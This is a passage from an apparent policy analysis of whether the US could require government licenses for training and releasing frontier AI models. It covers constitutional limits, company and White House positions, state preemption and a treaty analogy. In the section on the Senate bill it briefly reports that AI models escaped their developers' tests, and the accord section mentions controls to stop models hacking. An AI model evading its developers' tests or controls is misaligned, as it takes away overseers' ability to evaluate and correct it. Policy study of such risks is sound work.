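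The easy test has become less dependable since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children. The court objected that the law made companies give an opinion on what was harmful, and it treated the reports as speech even though they would go to the state, not the public.

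xAI has brought the first big test for AI. It sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, but he applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might eventually win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act look more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than AB 2013 because they require a company to judge catastrophic risks as well as list facts. The states can reasonably reply that the developer writes its own framework and the law doesn't dictate its conclusions. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and connect them to the product. The December executive order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

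A license could be easier to defend than a disclosure law in one respect, because inspecting a data center's security doesn't force the company to express an opinion about catastrophic risk. But a license requirement also stops the company from acting without approval, and most approval schemes would require risk reports anyway. A licensing statute would therefore usually face challenges both to the compelled speech and to the restriction on acting.

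### Why the authority must be explicit

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under a general phrase in the Clean Air Act. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

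Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would count as a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They consider the Defense Production Act a poor basis for licensing, although President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. The Act lets a president put defense orders first and collect information, but its purpose is to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market. The June export letter to Anthropic raises similar doubts.

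Congress therefore has to name the main powers in the statute: to approve training, internal use and release, to attach conditions, and to revoke approval. It can leave details to the office if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy with limits. The Court applied that fairly lenient rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) to uphold a telephone subsidy program. It also allowed a private company to help run the program, because the FCC made the final decisions. By that reasoning, private assessors could test models, but a public official should grant or refuse the license.

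Issuing the rules for an approval system could also take months. Before an agency can apply a major new rule, the White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review the draft, the public commonly has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can total 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Another law requires the budget office to approve standard forms that go to ten or more people. By Mark and Scher's figures, the steps before that 60-day review can take 208 days.

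The proposal calls for Congress to exempt AI licensing from both the budget office's review and public comment. Skipping the review seems reasonable for urgent changes, but skipping comment altogether would deprive the licensing office of outside expertise and make its standards easier to attack as arbitrary. Congress could write the first standards into the statute and let the licensing office issue urgent updates that take effect immediately, receive public comment afterward, and expire after a year.

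### Notice, a hearing and a judge

The Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, and a license that someone already holds can count as property. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended an uninsured clergyman's driving license after a child rode her bicycle into the side of his car, without considering whether he was to blame. The Supreme Court ruled that he should have had a hearing on that question first.

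A company that is only applying has a weaker claim. *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) held that a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement", not just a hope. But a statute that tells the office to approve every applicant who meets fixed criteria would probably create an entitlement. Clear criteria therefore give companies more rights, but they are still worth having because vague ones would endanger the whole scheme. Mark and Scher suggest that licenses should expire unless renewed, so that nobody acquires a permanent right to train.

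In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled poultry before hearing the owner's objections. The Administrative Procedure Act makes a similar exception for federal licenses. An agency must give the holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking a license, unless the holder acted willfully or public safety requires otherwise. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act follow the same pattern.

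Fines need a different procedure. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that the securities regulator couldn't impose penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. Courts might treat a fine for unlicensed training differently, but Congress could avoid the argument by requiring the office to sue for fines in federal court.

### What a defensible statute would contain

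- A finding that frontier development affects interstate commerce, with any treaty as a second basis.
- An express ban on training, internal use or release without a license, above a compute threshold that the office can change within stated limits.
- A federal licensing office, with state help only by agreement, and a clause on which state laws survive.
- A closed list of grounds for refusal, such as weak security, failed containment or significant help with a biological weapon, and a ban on refusing a model for its political views.
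- No license for publishing research papers or ordinary source code.
- Fixed deadlines, written reasons, and a duty on the office to prove the danger it relies on.
- A quick appeal to a federal court that can examine the evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- Notice and a hearing before revocation, with immediate suspension in an emergency and a hearing within days.

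## Who wants approval powers, who opposes them and what could change

A licensing statute that satisfied the courts would still need to pass Congress and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Since 2023, politicians and companies have moved away from licensing and then partly back toward it.

### From Altman's license to transparency

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take licenses away. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline under which an independent body would license developers of the most advanced models. Their 2025 testing bill was weaker because it set no minimum score.

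California came closest to a strict law with SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sued developers who broke these rules. But even this bill was not a licensing law, because no official would have had to approve a model in advance.

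OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. After legislators softened the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous, that it could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

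These reasons don't fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, since it also applies only to models above 10^26 operations and also ignores the setting in which people use them. The bigger difference from the vetoed bill is that SB 53 doesn't ban unreasonably risky releases. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment.

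By May 2025, Altman had changed his position. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him that month how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would be, he said it would be "disastrous". President Trump had returned to office promising to remove obstacles to AI, and competition with China had become the usual argument against new rules.

Congress again considered blocking models in 2026, and the idea gained support after models escaped from their developers' tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such decisions in federal court. The senators had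 not decided how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

A power to block unsafe models doesn't by itself require developers to ask permission. Most of the support that has returned since 2023 is for blocking dangerous models, which is easier to defend politically because it doesn't affect other models.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page document commits each of them to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

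1. Internal controls on a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, including controls to stop it from hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training, which many of the bills in Congress do not. But each company chooses its own auditor. The accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also gives no official the power to stop anything. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord is weaker than California's law, which lets the state sue a company that breaks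 its own framework.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Such a law would require companies to be audited but would not require them to obtain a license.

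Trump opposes slowing development. He has dismissed calls to do so as "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and at the signing he said the race with China would have a winner and a loser. His administration has also resisted state disclosure rules. In February, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

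The June export letter to Anthropic fits this record poorly because it imposed an approval requirement on two models overnight. The administration seems to object less to having approval powers than to a statute that would require it to use them. A statute would also limit those powers by requiring evidence and reasons.

### What the companies will accept

OpenAI moved back toward supporting regulation on September 9. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, and urged Congress to act before adjourning in December.

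Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds "pre-deployment evaluation gates" to the list. If an official could block a model's release at this stage, the gate would be a license. If a developer only had to complete the tests, whatever the results, it would be closer to the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. OpenAI's position leaves both possibilities open because the company didn't endorse a particular federal bill (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, 2026). OpenAI also wanted to define the conditions that would justify slowing or stopping development, and to exempt open models.

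Anthropic has made more detailed proposals. A spokesperson said its October draft bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", but the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a judge. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Amodei's November outline is much closer to advance approval because it includes a waiting period, but it doesn't yet commit the company to a licensing bill.

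Meta has mostly supported voluntary measures. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a "significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. But in July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code went far beyond the AI Act. Since Meta rejected a code about documents and risk assessments, it is unlikely to welcome a licensing requirement.

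Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent. Its cofounder Marc Andreessen warned in a 2023 essay that big AI companies wanted regulation to form a government-protected cartel. The firm would rather punish harmful uses of AI than regulate its development, although its December 2025 plan for Congress accepted a national transparency standard. In August 2025, it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favored strict AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was also one of the fund's first backers, and he signed the White House accord for OpenAI a year later.

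Critics close to the White House similarly see the labs' new proposals as a way to protect the labs' dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI replies that the rules should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models. That answers the point about costs fairly well, but a company that helps write the tests could still shape them to suit its own models.

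The table compares five positions.

| Who | Disclosure | Emergency power to stop a model | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Prefers voluntary audits; opposed Utah's bill | Used export controls in June 2026 | June executive order disclaims mandatory licensing |
| OpenAI | Yes | Wants agreed conditions for slowing or stopping | Wants "evaluation gates", which it has not defined |
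| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, through a judge | Amodei has outlined something close to it |
| Governor Newsom | Signed SB 53 | Recommends one for California | Recommends independent testing, which might or might not delay a release |
| FRONTIER Act sponsors | Yes | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary | No |

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump responded by promising vetoes. But he left some room for a deal, telling the New York Times that "they have to come to us" and that he was open to good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

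Democrats can't pass a licensing law alone. They would usually need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Even with everyone present and every Democrat in favor, that would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Not every Democrat would vote for it, because the party hasn't agreed on a plan. Crowell &amp; Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several:

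- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.
- Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a number of federal safeguards are in place.
- Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
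- Senator Mark Warner would have a federal standards agency lead the testing and verification of models.

The Sanders and Casar bill could lead to licensing, since the new agency would need some way to decide which work could resume. Lieu's proposal is an emergency power. Whether Warner's proposal could lead to licensing depends on what happens to a model that fails. Wiener, the author of SB 1047, has won a House seat. His agenda consists of independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection, and he has not made a license one of his main demands.

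Some Republicans support binding rules too. Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, said the act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", Ripon Advance reports. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is one of three chairs of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

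Committee politics could slow all of this. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. A licensing bill would probably need the agreement of several committees because it would involve commerce, national security, courts and spending.

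### Polls and their wording

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. This gives politicians a reason to do something about AI. But the poll question didn't cover approval of models, and voters angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as voters afraid of a pandemic.

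The 2024 polls on SB 1047 show how much wording matters. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked Californians about a bill that would require safety tests for advanced AI and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". In late August, 70% supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new state agency and might make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying bureaucrats. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

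When Gallup asked people to choose in 2025, 80% prioritized keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% prioritized developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This is better evidence because the question mentions a drawback of rules, but "rules" could mean just a requirement to publish a report.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closer to asking about licensing in a 2024 survey. It gave registered voters arguments on both sides, then asked whether certain AI programs should have to pass a government test before anyone could use them. About four in five were in favor, including large majorities of both parties. But the question covered programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and not the training of general-purpose models. A useful poll for Congress would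 test support for requiring companies to get permission before training a powerful model, even if American companies then faced months of delay that foreign ones didn't.

### The bargain over state law

The most plausible route to a federal approval power is a trade in which companies would accept a federal official who could stop their models, and Congress would override state AI laws in return.

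Companies have practical reasons to consider this. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, wants a "harmonized national approach" and argues that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most, Keith reports. Companies have to comply with state laws every day but may never receive an emergency order. The federal government has already taken two models off the market without a hearing, so a statute with hearings and appeals could give companies more protection than they have now.

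CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, including rules on hiring and chatbots. The frontier laws affect only a few companies, so preempting them alone would save far less.

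Attempts to preempt state AI laws without offering much in return have failed repeatedly. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The three-year freeze in the June 2026 House draft met similar resistance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic sponsor, to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, objected that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

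Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose disclosure bill the White House had opposed, told a panel in Washington on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His view shows that the dispute doesn't simply follow party lines.

Federal pressure can change state AI laws even without a federal statute. Colorado rewrote its law on AI discrimination in May, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

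Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her party, the Democrats, has less reason to give up state power after the midterms, because it now holds 30 governorships and has won full control of six more states. The incidents of 2026 also made it harder to argue that the danger the states were regulating wasn't real.

But this floor takes away much of what industry would get from the trade, because a company would face both federal emergency orders and stricter California rules. That may be why Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. OpenAI and Anthropic might still accept a floor. OpenAI has promised to support state laws until Congress acts, and Anthropic argued in June that states should keep all their lawmaking power unless Congress passed a strong law, CNA reports. But Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws, presumably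 because the company considers its own bill strong enough.

A true license would make the floor harder to sustain. If the federal government approved a model and California could still refuse it, the developer would gain little from federal approval, and Congress might well insist on a single decision. Fiefia has suggested a division that could help, in which the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states would handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without a broad ban on state laws. Either idea could win a majority, but only if the federal law were strong enough for states to trust it.

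### Would a treaty come before national licensing?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but made no joint commitments. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). None of these arrangements limits training or obliges either country to license it.

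The EU isn't pressing for licensing either. In the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as a simplification, European legislators postponed the requirement for advance approval of some high-risk systems and made it easier to act afterward. They would probably hesitate to reopen the AI Act to add a frontier license unless the United States had one, because companies would complain that only Europe was making them wait.

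The ozone treaty is a helpful precedent for the order of events:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Congress gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate substances that threaten the ozone layer |
| 1978 | The United States bans most uses of the chemicals in spray cans |
| 1985 | Governments agree on a framework convention without any limits |
| 1986 | American producers begin to support international limits |
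| 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which sets limits |
| 1988 | The Senate approves it by 83 votes to 0, and the EPA issues rules to carry it out |
| 1990 | Congress passes a much fuller law |
| 1997 | Governments add the duty to license imports and exports |

A partial national law came before the treaty, which then prompted stricter national laws. Licensing came last, after smuggling had exposed a gap. American producers changed their position partly because they expected further rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. AI companies would have a similar motive if Congress passed a strong law. OpenAI already argues that the United States must set credible standards at home to lead abroad, and that compatible international standards will be necessary.

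The comparison has an important weakness, because governments that see AI as a race have a much stronger reason to cheat on a treaty or stay out of it. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, and no country expected to gain global dominance by making more refrigerant.

The order also depends on who is president. Congress could in theory pass a licensing law over Trump's veto, but it can't make him negotiate or ratify a treaty. Eleven Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats to approve a treaty, the same number needed to override a veto. Unless Trump changes his mind, national legislation looks more likely than a treaty before January 2029, and an emergency power looks more likely than a license.

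### Signs to watch

Several events in 2027 would show whether approval in advance is becoming more likely.

- **The wording of the new bills.** A clause that forbids training or release "unless" an official has approved it would be a clear move toward licensing. If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps only emergency orders, its sponsors will have chosen suspension.
- **OpenAI's gates and Amodei's waiting period.** Support for licensing would be much more credible if either company published text that let an official say no.
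- **Money for testing.** Congress could pass a licensing law without funding it, but a large increase in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's $15 million budget would suggest that it expected the office to make real decisions.
- **California's next bill.** It would be a form of licensing if the state could hold a model back until it passed the independent tests that Newsom recommends.
- **Preemption.** A federal ceiling with no federal license would make approval less likely, while a floor would leave the states free to require it.
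- **The EU's next amendment.** A proposal to cover training runs before release would point toward licensing, and another postponement of the high-risk rules would point away from it.
- **The agenda with China.** Talks about incidents can continue for years without leading to licensing. Talks about inspecting data centers or limiting training runs would mean that the two governments had begun to discuss what a licensing treaty would need.
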